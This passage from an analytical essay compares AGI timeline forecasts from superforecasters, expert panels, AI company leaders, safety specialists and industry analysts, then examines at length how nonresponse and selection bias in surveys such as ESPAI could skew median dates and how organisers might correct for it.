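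The spring figures, which predate the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, are LEAP's most recent AGI dates because its later surveys covered other subjects. Wave 9, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10 covered possible benefits, as the title of *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* suggests.

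In the same spring survey, unlike in earlier studies, the public gave a later date than experts did. When asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the public gave a median of 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In Walsh's survey, by contrast, readers expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers did. The participants may account for some of this difference. Most of LEAP's public participants had taken part in long research projects before, and they see current figures before they answer, while Walsh's readers had just clicked through from an article about a victory for AI. The questions are also very different, and someone who expects slow progress on a specific test may still think that human-level AI, a vaguer idea, is close.

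### How the superforecasters caught up

Answers to the Bostrom and LEAP questions are easier to compare when both are expressed as the chance of AGI by a fixed year. The LEAP figures for 2050 are the approximate products described above.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, XPT 2022 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2050, LEAP 2026 | a little over 40% | about 40% |
| By 2100, XPT 2022 | 74.8% | 85% |
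| By 2100, LEAP 2026 | 80% | 80% |

The superforecasters' chance for 2050 roughly doubled, while the experts' fell slightly. Almost all of the convergence therefore came from the superforecasters.

The simplest explanation is that the superforecasters changed their minds as AI improved. They had more to correct than the experts because they had underestimated progress on several AI tests by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This explanation would also fit the 2023 study, in which sceptics resisted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would persuade them.

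LEAP provides direct evidence that panelists updated their forecasts, though over a shorter period and on a different question. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, and changes in wording or membership can't explain this because the same people answered the same question.

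The superforecasters still expected slightly less impact than the experts, even though their AGI date was three years earlier and their date for eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier. They may think AI will become capable sooner but change society more slowly. Saying that superforecasters are now the more bullish group would be an overstatement, especially since the three-year gap in AGI dates is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates.

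The change of question is a weaker explanation, because it would have had to raise the superforecasters' probabilities while lowering the experts', and there is no obvious reason why it would do both. Convincing half of a mixed panel is probably harder than convincing one philosopher who has written about AGI for decades. If so, the superforecasters changed their minds more than the table shows.

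The gap may also partly reflect who answered. Fewer than half of the XPT's superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and those who did may not have been typical. LEAP had less room for this kind of selection, since 60 of the 67 superforecasters it invited joined the panel. But selection alone seems unlikely to have doubled a median.

The change of experts probably matters much more. The XPT's figure came from at most 15 people, in a tournament that drew heavily on effective altruists. LEAP's came from a far larger panel, in which economists count for a quarter and people with ties to effective altruism for about an eighth after weighting. Most other forecasters moved towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2026, so the XPT's experts might well have given AGI by 2050 a much higher chance in 2026 than the 45.5% they gave in 2022. If so, the expert estimate looks unchanged only because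 LEAP's panel is more cautious than the XPT's, and some of the agreement between experts and superforecasters in 2026 comes from a new definition of "expert".

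## Company leaders, safety specialists, industry analysts and supercomputing practitioners

Many of the best-known AGI dates come from heads of AI companies, AI safety specialists and technology analysts rather than from surveys or panels. These people choose their own milestones, and few attach a probability, so their dates are hard to compare with survey results.

### Company leaders give dates without probabilities

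Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the clearest commitment to a timeline. In March 2025 it told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research was sceptical of this timeline and knew of no other AI company with an official one.

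Anthropic's statement gives a date and a definition, but "we expect" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. If early 2027 passes without such systems, the forecast will have been an ordinary miss at 55% but badly overconfident at 95%.

Leaders also change the milestone from one statement to the next. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a 2023 podcast interview. Amodei said that his answer depended on the threshold, and that an AI that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, which meant 2025 or 2026. The later date in his 2025 statement was for a system on a par with Nobel Prize winners, which is much harder to build, so comparing the two dates could wrongly suggest that his AGI forecast had slipped by a year.

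Other leaders have been less specific. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", apparently about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The analyst firm Forrester, which recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, thought the post sounded more like marketing than measurement.

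### Interviews with researchers inside and outside the leading companies

A few executives' public statements reveal little about what their staff believe. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left one of them, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

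The interviews were about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Field and colleagues asked no standard question about the date or probability of AGI, so their study can't show how many years separate company staff's estimates from those of academics. It's more useful for the reasons people gave.

Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by improving current systems step by step. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas to overcome. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

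One company researcher came close to giving a date. He assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling about every four months, and thought perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. Five doublings would take about 20 months, so AI would reach that length in spring 2027, counting from the time of the interviews. But his forecast was for a test of software skills, and he may have expected AGI much later.

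Interviewees offered two main explanations for the divide, both of which also apply to the executives' public dates. One is that company staff know more. A former employee of a leading company said that people inside had watched the models improve for years while earlier objections "turned out to be false". Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems to themselves. If they are right, outsiders will have less and less of the relevant evidence.

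The other explanation is that the companies need investors' money and so have a reason to exaggerate. Some interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to work there, so early dates could be common among staff even if nobody exaggerated.

Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, so a researcher had little to gain from trying to impress investors. The staff still mostly saw a clear path, which makes salesmanship a less likely explanation for their answers. But anonymity doesn't remove the effect of who chooses to join these companies, or of working every day with colleagues who expect AGI soon.

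Academics aren't a neutral baseline either. One said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it. Some academics therefore have reasons to give dates that are too late, just as company staff may have reasons to give dates that are too early, so the difference between the groups' estimates doesn't show which is further from the truth.

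Former employees could help to show whether the early dates come from inside knowledge or from the job itself, because they have seen unreleased systems but no longer depend on the company for a salary. People who left recently should mostly agree with those who stayed if the cause is inside knowledge, but former employees should drift towards the academics' views if it is the job.

Field and colleagues found mixed views among the four former employees in their study, too few to favour either explanation. Even a large survey would be harder to interpret because some people leave over disagreements with their colleagues, and some keep shares in the company after leaving.

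The study has other limits. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and they used Claude to classify interviewees' positions when comparing groups. A professor from China told them that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. That seems to conflict with ESPAI, in which respondents educated in China gave much earlier dates than those educated in the United States. But a person can expect human-level AI soon without expecting it to improve itself explosively, and one professor's impression is weak evidence about a whole country.

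### Safety specialists rely heavily on one study of one company

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes probabilities and defines its milestones, which makes its forecasts much easier to interpret than the executives' statements. Its members have also changed their dates often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August he gave a 50% chance that a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029. By November he and his five co-authors all thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

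This is not a return to an old prediction, although the 2025 scenario had 2027 in its title. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

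The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

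METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The arithmetic is roughly:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This result depends heavily on the guess that AI was responsible for 80% of the speed-up. If the share were only 40%, the result would be about 1.4. Even if 80% is right, METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, which gives a result between 1.2 and 2.6. Outsiders can't check all the reasoning, because the public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the faster progress.

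Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
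| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point of a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These five forecasts fall within about a year and a half of one another, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and all assume that a recent trend will continue or accelerate. If Anthropic's progress since late 2025 turned out to be a temporary burst, most of these dates would move later. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. They also published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

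METR's result was unlikely under their own model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. When a trusted model and a new measurement differ this much, either could be wrong. Suppose someone gives the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% if it weren't. Her new probability should be 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. To treat the speed-up as established, she would need to trust METR more or the model less.

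Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong, but found no firm explanation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the move towards earlier dates was right but some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace of development.

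If Mowshowitz is right about that, the specialists' dates and the companies' dates rest on much the same evidence. Counting them as two separate groups that both expect very rapid progress would then partly count Anthropic's experience twice. METR's study does add something, because its researchers questioned the staff and examined the data instead of taking the company's word, but its evidence still comes from only one company.

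### How interest in the subject selects the specialists

The selection effect that may make AGI researchers' estimates earlier probably applies to safety specialists too, and it continues after they enter the field. Someone who studied AI for a year and decided that AGI was a century away would probably move on to another subject, and would have little reason to publish a revised date every quarter. This leaves more of the discussion to people who expect AGI sooner.

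Samotsvety's 2023 forecast doesn't give fully independent support to the AI Futures Project's early dates, because Eli Lifland has been a leading member of both groups.

Safety specialists may also have a motive to give early dates. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or substantial slowing of the most advanced AI development, and a 2027 date strengthens that case. But their past revisions are evidence that they don't simply choose dates to support their policy. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a 2026 compilation of forecasts, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, which made their warnings less urgent, and then earlier again in 2026.

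### Industry analysts give three incompatible answers

Technology analysts write for investors and corporate customers, and some of them now include AGI in their forecasts. The boldest recent example is from the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the nine predictions from the report's October 2026 edition. The last is, in full, "AGI 2027," whereas most of the others describe an event that people could look for, such as a US state requiring businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents.

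The AGI 2027 prediction has no probability attached and doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether anyone can score the prediction, found only a one-line reason for it, that AI is progressing very fast. Lee says leaving AGI undefined may be more honest, since experts don't agree on what it means. That isn't a very good defence, because a forecaster can choose a definition for one prediction without insisting that it is the right one, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for LEAP.

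In his launch essay, *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich cites an internal Anthropic measure by which Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. He adds that people still set and supervise the tasks, and that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement. Benaich invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in optimism about the field.

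Forrester says AGI arrived in 2026. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. It divides AGI into four stages and thinks GPT-6 Astra has just reached the first. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, before the system existed. But a first-stage system only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is far less than most people mean by *general* intelligence.

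Gartner, another analyst firm, gives the latest date. Its 2025 "Hype Cycle", a yearly chart of new technologies, put AGI more than ten years away, BigDATAwire reported. According to SpotlightAR's *Key findings from the hype cycle for artificial intelligence 2025*, Gartner described AGI as a machine that can match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Gartner forecasts adoption, which comes after invention. The equivalent table from Gartner (2024) is headed "Years to Mainstream Adoption", so a working AGI could exist for years before Gartner's date.

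Forrester's "already here" and Gartner's "after 2035" could therefore both be correct. Supervised systems might be useful in one field today, while systems that do everything might become common only in the late 2030s. Without a shared definition, we can infer almost nothing from the gap of at least nine years about how differently the two firms see AI progress.

In autumn 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts and analysts how likely it was that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The centre described AGI as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains. Of the 231 who answered, 45% thought such a consensus very or somewhat likely, 49% thought it very or somewhat unlikely, and 6% didn't know.

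The 45% is a share of people rather than a probability, but it gives a rough estimate of the middle respondent's date. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, slightly fewer than half of those with an opinion (45 out of 94) thought that consensus would probably come by 2040, so the median year would be shortly after 2040.

The AI researchers who answered ESPAI that same autumn gave a pooled median of 2047 for HLMI, a stricter milestone. But the centre asked about scientific agreement, which could come years after the first AGI. These differences skew the comparison in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so the gap of a few years doesn't show that the centre's respondents were more optimistic than the researchers.

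### Why a compilation of forecasts is not a sample

Analysts and journalists often put such dates on one chart, together with survey results and forecasting sites, and look for the middle. The result depends on which entries they include. Suppose a chart shows five well-known people who all expect AGI in 2028, a forecasting site at 2033, a survey of researchers at 2047 and an expert panel at 2050. The median is 2028. Leaving out three of the five people moves it to 2033, even though no forecast has changed. This method also gives one executive's remark the same weight as a survey of 2,778 researchers.

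FutureSearch's chart is more careful but has the same problem. It has 15 entries, including Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the forecasting site Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Three of the entries are people who wrote *AI 2027* together. The compiler looked for people who had published at least two precise forecasts, and notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions. He admits that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people he included.

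The chart is better evidence about changes over time, because it follows the same forecasters, so changes in who was included can't explain the shifts. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several, including Amodei, moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. But the forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new models, so a dozen of them moving together is much weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion independently.

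### What supercomputing practitioners could add

People who design and run supercomputers know a lot about chips, power supplies and how hard it is to make thousands of processors work together. No published poll appears to give their median date for AGI, so it is unclear whether they expect it earlier or later than other groups do.

Their knowledge would matter most to forecasts in which computing power determines how fast AI advances. In 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers raised computing power as a possible limit on automated AI research. Some saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. If AGI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest training runs, reaching that level would take about five years with available computing power quadrupling every year. It would take about ten years if shortages of electricity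 or chips held growth to a doubling each year.

A supercomputing specialist may be well placed to judge how fast computing capacity will grow, but she has no special knowledge of whether AGI needs ten, 1,000 or a million times today's capacity. If capacity doubles each year, reaching those levels would take about three, ten or twenty years. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power that AGI needs. Asking these specialists how fast capacity can grow, and combining their answers with AI researchers' estimates of how much is necessary, would therefore be more useful than asking them for an AGI date.

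## Who is invited and who replies

When company leaders and analysts volunteer a date for AGI, nobody can count the similar people who didn't offer one. When a survey is sent to a list of people, the non-respondents can be counted, and in the surveys of AI researchers they are the majority. In ESPAI's first round, 79% of the invited researchers didn't answer, and the share was higher in later rounds.

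People's views about AGI can affect who ends up in a survey at three points: when they choose a field, when organisers decide whom to invite, and when those people decide whether to answer. Mild effects at each point can add up to a large one. Suppose a third of all computer scientists expect AGI before 2045, which is odds of 1 to 2. If people with early dates are 1.5 times as likely to go into AI research, 1.5 times as likely to get an invitation once there, and 1.5 times as likely to answer it, the odds among respondents are:

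0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7

That corresponds to 63%, so a minority view in computer science would be the majority view in the survey.

Who chooses to enter AI research is a source of bias only for some purposes. A survey of what AI researchers believe should include everyone who became one, whatever drew them in. But when a survey is used to predict when AGI will arrive, the result can be skewed by who enters the field, who is invited and who replies.

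### Lists, chosen panels and open links

ESPAI's organisers use a fixed rule to decide whom to invite. Other organisers choose people individually, as Murphy and colleagues partly did for LEAP. Some surveys have no invitation list. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes one that stayed open for seven weeks from the end of November 2024 and collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025.

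| Study | Who could take part | Invited | Replied | Payment and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four chosen groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | One group had heard about the poll at its conference |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Paid; invitation didn't mention the content |
| Walsh's readers, 2017 | Anyone who followed a link | No list | 548 | Link in an article about AI and jobs |
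| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | Also covered ethics, governance and immigration |
| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of authors at the same two conferences | About 4,300 | 738 (17%) | Vague invitation |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 (15%) | $50; "the future of AI progress" |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | Tens of thousands | 1,580 (perhaps 7% or less) | Vague invitation |
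| Dean and Lifland, 2024–25 | Open survey | No list | 421 after filtering | AI progress in 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | Chosen individuals | 67 | 60 (90%) | $1,000 a year; a panel on AI |

The 2024 response rate is an estimate. AI Impacts gives the number of respondents as 1,580, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has mentioned that only a handful "out of tens of thousands" used a link to explain why they weren't taking part. If at least 20,000 people didn't reply, the response rate was about 7% or lower, roughly half the 2023 rate. Any change in predicted dates between the two rounds would then be harder to interpret, because response rates may have fallen more among some kinds of people than others.

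The 2019 response rate also overstates how many people gave usable forecasts. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 didn't answer the forecasting questions, and Zhang and colleagues excluded a few more for unusable answers. That left 296, or 11% of the authors they had contacted. Some of the 214 may never have seen the forecasting questions, because a technical error removed some of those questions from part of the surveys. In ESPAI's 2023 round, by contrast, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, on average.

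LEAP's superforecasters have by far the best response rate in the table, but this only shows that the 60 who joined are a good guide to the 67 on the list. If the organisers had happened to pick superforecasters with unusually early or late forecasts, even a 100% response rate wouldn't have corrected the skew. A fixed rule such as "all authors at these conferences" protects against this, though it usually brings a lower response rate because the organisers can't build a relationship with 20,000 people.

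Open surveys have neither protection. Nobody can calculate a response rate for Dean and Lifland's survey, because nobody can count the people who saw it and didn't respond. Forecasting sites are similar, since their members choose whether to join, which questions to answer and when to update. Grace and colleagues note that the median year for AGI on one of these sites, Metaculus, was 2039 in 2023. Their own survey gave 2047 for HLMI that year, but HLMI is a different milestone, so the eight-year gap may have nothing to do with who took part.

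*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median probability of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a very similar question in ESPAI's 2023 round. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the Harvard survey also took place more than two years later and used slightly different wording. Both questions were about risk, so the gap can't be converted into a difference in AGI timelines.

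### What the people who didn't answer could change

ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 left limits of 7.5% and 92.5% around a view held by half of the respondents. The 21% rate in 2016 was only slightly better. If half of those respondents expected AGI before some year, the share among everyone invited was between 10.5% (if none of the silent 79% agreed) and 89.5% (if all of them did). In general, if r is the response rate and s is the share of respondents with early dates, the limits are:

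lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The limits are 1 − r apart, however many people are on the list. For LEAP's superforecasters, the same calculation gives limits of about 45% and 55%.

The estimate could have reached the lower limit in 2016 only if everyone who expected an early date had replied, compared with about 12% of everyone else. It would be extraordinary for people who expected early dates to be 8.5 times as likely to reply.

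A more moderate assumption is that people with early dates are twice as likely to answer. Imagine a list of 300 people, of whom 100 have early dates and 200 have late ones. If 30% of the first group and 15% of the second reply, the organisers get 30 answers from each. Half of the respondents have early dates, but only a third of the people on the list do. In general, if p is the true share:

2p / (2p + (1 − p)) = 1/2

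This gives 2p = 1 − p, so p is one third. For an overall response rate of 21%, the two groups' rates would have to be 31.5% and 15.75%.

This makes the respondents' median year earlier than the median for everyone on the list. If everyone on the list is ordered from earliest date to latest, the people with early dates make up the first third, and the halfway point falls a quarter of the way through the people with late dates. Those late dates fill the upper half of the respondents' answers, so the list's true median is at the 62.5th percentile of the respondents' dates instead of the 50th. If the respondents' dates were spread evenly between 2030 and 2090, the median would move from 2060 to about 2067.

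A twofold difference in willingness to answer might move the median by seven or eight years. That is a serious error, but it's less than half the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two question formats in 2023. The shift would be larger if respondents disagreed more, or if willingness to answer kept falling as people's dates got later instead of dropping once.

### Grace's defence of ESPAI

Critics of ESPAI say that a 15% response rate is too low, especially for a survey that spent so much on payments. They also suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer a survey from an organisation known to share that worry. On 31 October 2025 AI Impacts published a detailed reply by Grace. Most of it concerns the survey's results on extinction, and some of her arguments are weaker when applied to its forecast dates.

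She replies that the response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. This is a fair answer to the charge that ESPAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't reduce the possible bias, which is the same whether or not the rate is normal.

The records of who opened the survey are more helpful. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened it in 2023, of whom 492 left without answering anything. About 15,700 people with working addresses didn't reply, so roughly 97% of them never saw a single question. The questions can't have put them off, and many probably never read the email. Once people had started, 95% reached the end. (In 2022 only 73% did, so that round is less secure.)

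People could have decided whether to take the survey from the invitation alone. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, so someone who thinks extinction is a silly topic had little reason to delete it. But it did describe the survey as being about "the future of AI progress", and it linked to earlier rounds. Grace points out that the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about timelines. That is reassuring for the answers on extinction but slightly worrying for the dates, because a researcher who expects AI to change everything within ten years may find timelines more interesting than one who expects little to happen. The 2016 invitation protected better against this bias because it didn't mention the survey's content at all.

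The organisers' names don't seem to have affected the response rate much. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, which roughly doubled it. AI Impacts concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment, because Grace was also changing other parts of the email to find whatever worked best.

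Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that a few sceptics refuse on principle, but argues that both groups are small. Her figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the two groups could shift the timelines. Suppose half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI before some year. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about its timing. If all of them expected HLMI before that year, leaving them out would lower the share to (50 − 7.6) / (100 − 7.6), or 46%. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, which Grace thinks is too high. If all of these were sceptics who expected HLMI later, and the other non-respondents resembled the remaining 92.4% of respondents, the share among everyone invited would be about 42%.

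In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found that 8% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. This supports Grace's claim that committed enthusiasts and objectors can't have distorted the results very much, but it doesn't rule out distortion from milder interest spread across many people. Another 31% had thought "a lot" about the question, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for the people who didn't reply. If it was only 15%, interest in the subject had a large effect on who replied.

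Her best argument on extinction is that the respondents who had thought least about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. People with so little interest are unlikely to have taken part because of their fears. Splitting the HLMI dates by how much respondents had thought about timing would be a similar test for timelines, though it would still leave out people too uninterested to reply.

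### Why similar traits don't prove similar beliefs

AI Impacts also looked up public information about people who didn't answer. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that respondents had slightly weaker publication records and were more likely to work in academia.

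The 2023 comparison covered random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference the organisers found. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average author, and people educated in Asia were 84% as likely.

Organisers can correct for differences like these if they know how the groups' dates differ. People educated in Asia made up 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region was known, so their share of the list was probably about 39 / 0.84, or 46%. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Giving them seven more percentage points of the weight would move the overall date earlier by less than a year (0.07 × 11 ≈ 0.8). The missing industry researchers are harder to correct for. If they share the views of the leading companies' staff, the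 published date is too late, whereas critics of the survey usually fear that it is too early.

These corrections only work for traits that the organisers can look up. Suppose a list contains 1,000 authors, and half of the men, women, professors and students alike expect AGI early. If 20% of the early half and 10% of the late half reply, the 150 respondents will match the list on sex and seniority, apart from chance, but two thirds of them will expect AGI early, compared with half of the list. Checking sex and seniority can't reveal this bias, because neither is related to when the authors expect AGI.

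This may be roughly true of real researchers. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, traits of this kind explained at most 16% of the variation in forecasts. A sample could therefore match the field perfectly on all of these traits and still be badly unrepresentative in what people had read, whom they talked to or how they interpreted the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016, ruling out a large bias only from the traits they had measured.

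The trait comparisons give some idea of how large an effect is plausible. Working in industry affects how busy people are, what their employer lets them discuss and how much $50 matters to them, and it produced a ratio of about 1.6. It would be surprising if a private opinion about AGI had a much larger effect on people who had read only a vague email. With a ratio of 1.6, the true share behind an observed 50% would be 38%, and the true median would be at about the 59th percentile of the answers. This is a guess by analogy, but it's more informative than limits of 10.5% and 89.5%.

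### Finding out what non-respondents think

Survey organisers could learn more from payments than they have so far, including whether people who are reluctant to reply give different dates. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so after four days the organisers decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group. This helped the response rate but ended an experiment that could have shown whether reluctant people's dates differ.

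Suppose 10% of an unpaid group reply and 55% of them give early dates, while 20% of a paid group reply and 50% of them give early dates. For every 100 people invited, that is 5.5 early answers without payment and 10 with it. Payment adds ten replies, 4.5 of them early, so 45% of the people who reply only when paid give early dates. The share may be lower still among people who don't reply even when paid. With about 1,000 people in each group, random error on the 45% would be at least 17 percentage points either way, so the experiment would need to be several times larger.

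An easier check is to compare the forecasts of people who replied to the first email with those of people who needed several reminders. If the forecast dates get later with each reminder, people who never replied would probably have given even later dates. If the dates don't change, that is weak evidence that the missing forecasts would have been similar, since people who answer the fourth email may have little in common with people who ignore all of them.

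The most reliable remedy is to choose a small random sample of non-respondents and try very hard to reach them. Suppose ESPAI's organisers had picked 300 of the people who didn't answer in 2023, phoned them and offered $300 each. If 210 had replied, and 84 of those had early dates, the share with early dates among all 300 would be between 28% (if none of the remaining 90 had early dates) and 58% (if all of them did). Combining this with the original respondents, half of whom had early dates, gives these limits for the whole list:

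0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 28% ≈ 31%

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 58% ≈ 57%

Random error would widen the limits by a few points at each end, but without the follow-up they are 7.5% and 92.5%. The payments would cost $63,000, less than the roughly $100,000 that Grace mentions spending on respondents. She suggests a similar approach, paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Even for $300, 70% of busy researchers might not agree, but a 50% response would still narrow the limits a great deal.

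Organisers could also hide the topic by putting one question about AGI near the end of a long survey on peer review, careers and computing budgets. People's views on AGI could then hardly affect whether they started. Some might skip the question, as many did in the 2019 survey, but the organisers could use their other answers to see what kind of person skips it. They would have to describe the survey honestly, but could call it "a survey of AI researchers about their field" without giving much away.

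These remedies don't address who gets invited. For invitations, organisers could publish the list of invitees, or a rule exact enough for others to reconstruct it. ESPAI already gives such a rule by naming the venues it recruits from. Hand-picked panels need to publish the names, because a phrase such as "leading experts" could describe almost anyone.

Caviola and Saad partly disclosed who took part, naming 26 of their 67 participants with their permission. They include Misha Yagudin, lead author of Samotsvety's 2023 AGI forecast, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the XPT's results. Readers can therefore see that the same small circle of people appears in several studies that look separate. A list of everyone invited would be even more useful, and it wouldn't have to reveal who replied or what they said.

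## Which groups' earlier forecasts came true

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, but the same groups have made many shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If AI experts were reliably more accurate than superforecasters on those questions, differences in knowledge or skill would explain part of the gap between the groups' AGI dates, and the experts' dates would deserve more trust. If the groups were equally accurate, the gap would have to come from something that short-term questions don't test.

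Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of how AI would perform on tests over one to four years, and nearly all forecasters underestimated progress. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions from 2022, but the gap has been much smaller since 2025.

### The 2022 tournament's AI questions

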